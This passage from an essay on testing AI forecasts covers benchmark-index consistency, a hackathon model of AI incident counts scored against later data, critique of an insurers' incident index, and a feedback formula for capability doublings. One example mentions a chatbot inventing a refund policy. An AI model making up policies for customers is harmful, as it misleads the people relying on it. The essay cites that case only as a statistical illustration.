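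AI researchers can copy Regnault by splitting the benchmarks in an index into two random halves and calculating the index from each. If one half shows twice as much progress as the other, the index isn't measuring a single quantity consistently. Ho and colleagues did a similar check by dropping random benchmarks, and their estimate of yearly progress changed only moderately. But AI research has no equivalent of Thomson's theory, so agreement between the halves wouldn't show that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability.

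### A forecast of incidents, and how it did

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon built a model of the AI Incident Database's annual counts. To test it, they predicted the count for each year from 2022 to 2024 using a model fitted only to earlier years. They compared these predictions with those of a simple rule, which took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by recent growth.

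| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had the smaller average error, but the simple rule was closer in two of the three years. The model's advantage comes entirely from 2024, so a different final year could have reversed the ranking.

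This was also an easier test than predicting the future. The team allowed the trend to change in 2021 because it had seen the counts rise from about then, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 would hardly have known. It also adjusted the width of its 90% prediction intervals until they covered all three years, so the perfect coverage is a result of the adjustment. Even without that adjustment, intervals that were right only two thirds of the time would cover all three years about 30% of the time.

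The forecast for 2025 is a better test, although the team already had data for part of that year. The team predicted 302 incidents, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. The two sources have slightly different counts for the same year. For 2024, the team had 215 incidents and Stanford HAI has 233. Comparing growth rates avoids most of this problem. The team predicted 40% growth, and the recorded growth was 55%.

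The model's forecasts have been too low all four times. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this would be 1 in 16. The most obvious explanation is that the model underestimates growth, though late additions to the database could also have raised the final counts.

The team's best-known claim is that incidents could increase 6 to 11 times by 2030. It divided its range for 2030, 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, by 215, which it describes as the figure for 2025, but its own table lists 215 for 2024. Dividing by its 2025 forecast of 302 instead gives an increase of 4 to 8 times. Accurate forecasts one year ahead would also be weak evidence for a forecast five years ahead, because small errors in the growth rate compound.

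In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) build an index of incidents and an index of usage for frontier AI, and examine the ratio between them. They also check how the result changes when they leave out one or two components. This check can show whether a single source drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that affects all the sources, such as growing press interest in AI.

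Several of the authors have a financial interest in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper says that co-authors don't necessarily endorse all its claims. Companies that sell insurance benefit if customers worry about AI risk, while AI developers benefit if harm per use looks low. These partly conflicting interests don't show that the comparison is wrong, but they are a good reason for someone without a stake in the result to recalculate it.

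Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Their examples go from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. But the worst case tends to get worse as the number of cases grows, even if the typical case stays the same. Suppose one incident in 500 involves a death. A year with 100 incidents then has an 18% chance of including a death, and a year with 1,000 has an 86% chance. To test the theory, we would have to compare each year's share of incidents that involve deaths, not its worst example.

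### What deduction adds

Once a theory has passed some tests, we can deduce what else would have to be true if it were correct. An important example concerns feedback, the possibility that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

Suppose the last doubling of AI capability, measured by time horizon, took T months. We can write the time for the next one as T × r, with

r = h/(s × a).

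h is how much more research the next doubling requires, s is how much research staff and computing power grow in the meantime, and a is how much more productive AI assistance makes that research. For example, if the next doubling requires 50% more research, h is 1.5. Every doubling takes the same amount of time when r equals 1. Progress slows down when r is above 1 and speeds up when it is below 1.

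If r stays below 1 forever, all future doublings together take only

T × r/(1 − r)

months. With T at 4 months and r at 0.9, capability would become infinite in three years. That can't happen, so we can deduce that r can't stay at 0.9 indefinitely. The formula doesn't tell us when it would change, and capability could grow enormously before then.

The ECI can be used to roughly test the recent value of r. The record ECI score rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, which corresponds to the time horizon doubling roughly every four months. If r were 0.9, the record should have risen by nearly 20 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Given the uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5's score, the actual pace could have been roughly 11 to 18 points a year, which counts against 0.9. A value of 0.95 remains possible because it predicts 17 points a year.

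An r of 0.95 is hard to distinguish from an r of 1 at first. Six more doublings would take 20 months at 0.95 and 24 months at 1. Steady progress so far is therefore evidence against strong feedback, but it doesn't rule out weaker feedback that would matter later.

Knowing r isn't enough to predict what happens if circumstances change. The two invented theories below agree completely about past progress.

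| | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research needed per doubling (h) | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| Growth in staff and computing power (s) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Growth in productivity from AI (a) | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Resulting r | 1 | 1 |
| Next three doublings if everything continues | 12 months | 12 months |
| Next three doublings if a falls to 1 | 13 months | 29 months |

In the last row, AI assistance stops improving, perhaps because developers restrict the use of their newest models in research. Progress hardly slows under the first theory, but under the second, the next three doublings take more than twice as long as before.

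We can't distinguish these theories using any capability series, however long or accurate, because both predict the same series until *a* changes. Koopmans described this difficulty in economics, where several relationships combine to produce one observed pattern. He thought economists could separate the relationships only by making assumptions about the form of each one, because they couldn't experiment on a whole economy.

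AI researchers can test part of this theory directly by giving similar research teams AI models from different years and measuring how quickly each team finishes the same projects. This would give an estimate of *a*, although short projects might miss the effects of scarce computing power or slow training runs. The deduction is useful here because it identifies the missing measurement.

### When there is little time to wait

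The main objection to this procedure is that AI may change before the results arrive. Trout and colleagues make this argument about insurance. Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for frontier AI because models based on past losses will always lag behind the technology. They suggest setting prices partly by how well a customer's AI system performs in tests.

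Test results would provide information sooner, but relying on them assumes the theory that systems with better results cause fewer losses. Insurers would still have to check this theory by comparing claims from customers with high and low scores. In the meantime, they could base prices on the test results and change the prices if the theory failed.

Fast progress can also make a test quicker. Suppose time horizons double every four months under one theory and every six months under another. After a year, the first predicts three doublings and the second predicts two. If the measured growth has a typical error of half a doubling, that gap is just large enough to separate the theories. If the doubling times were two and three months, the same gap would appear after six months.

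This advantage disappears if the measurements can't keep up with progress. METR's estimates became unreliable above 16 hours, so waiting would not have helped distinguish between two theories about longer horizons on that set of tasks. Preparing harder tasks early can therefore save more time than relaxing the standard of evidence later. Theories about rare harms are harder to test, because even rapid progress may produce too few cases.

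A government can sometimes justify acting on a theory before testing it. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being right, and a precaution costing $50 million would prevent $1 billion of harm if it is. The expected benefit is $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking even though the theory is probably wrong. If a test later reduces the chance to 3%, the expected benefit falls to $30 million and the government should stop paying for the precaution. If the precaution cost only $5 million, it would be worth taking at either probability, so there would be no reason to wait for the test.
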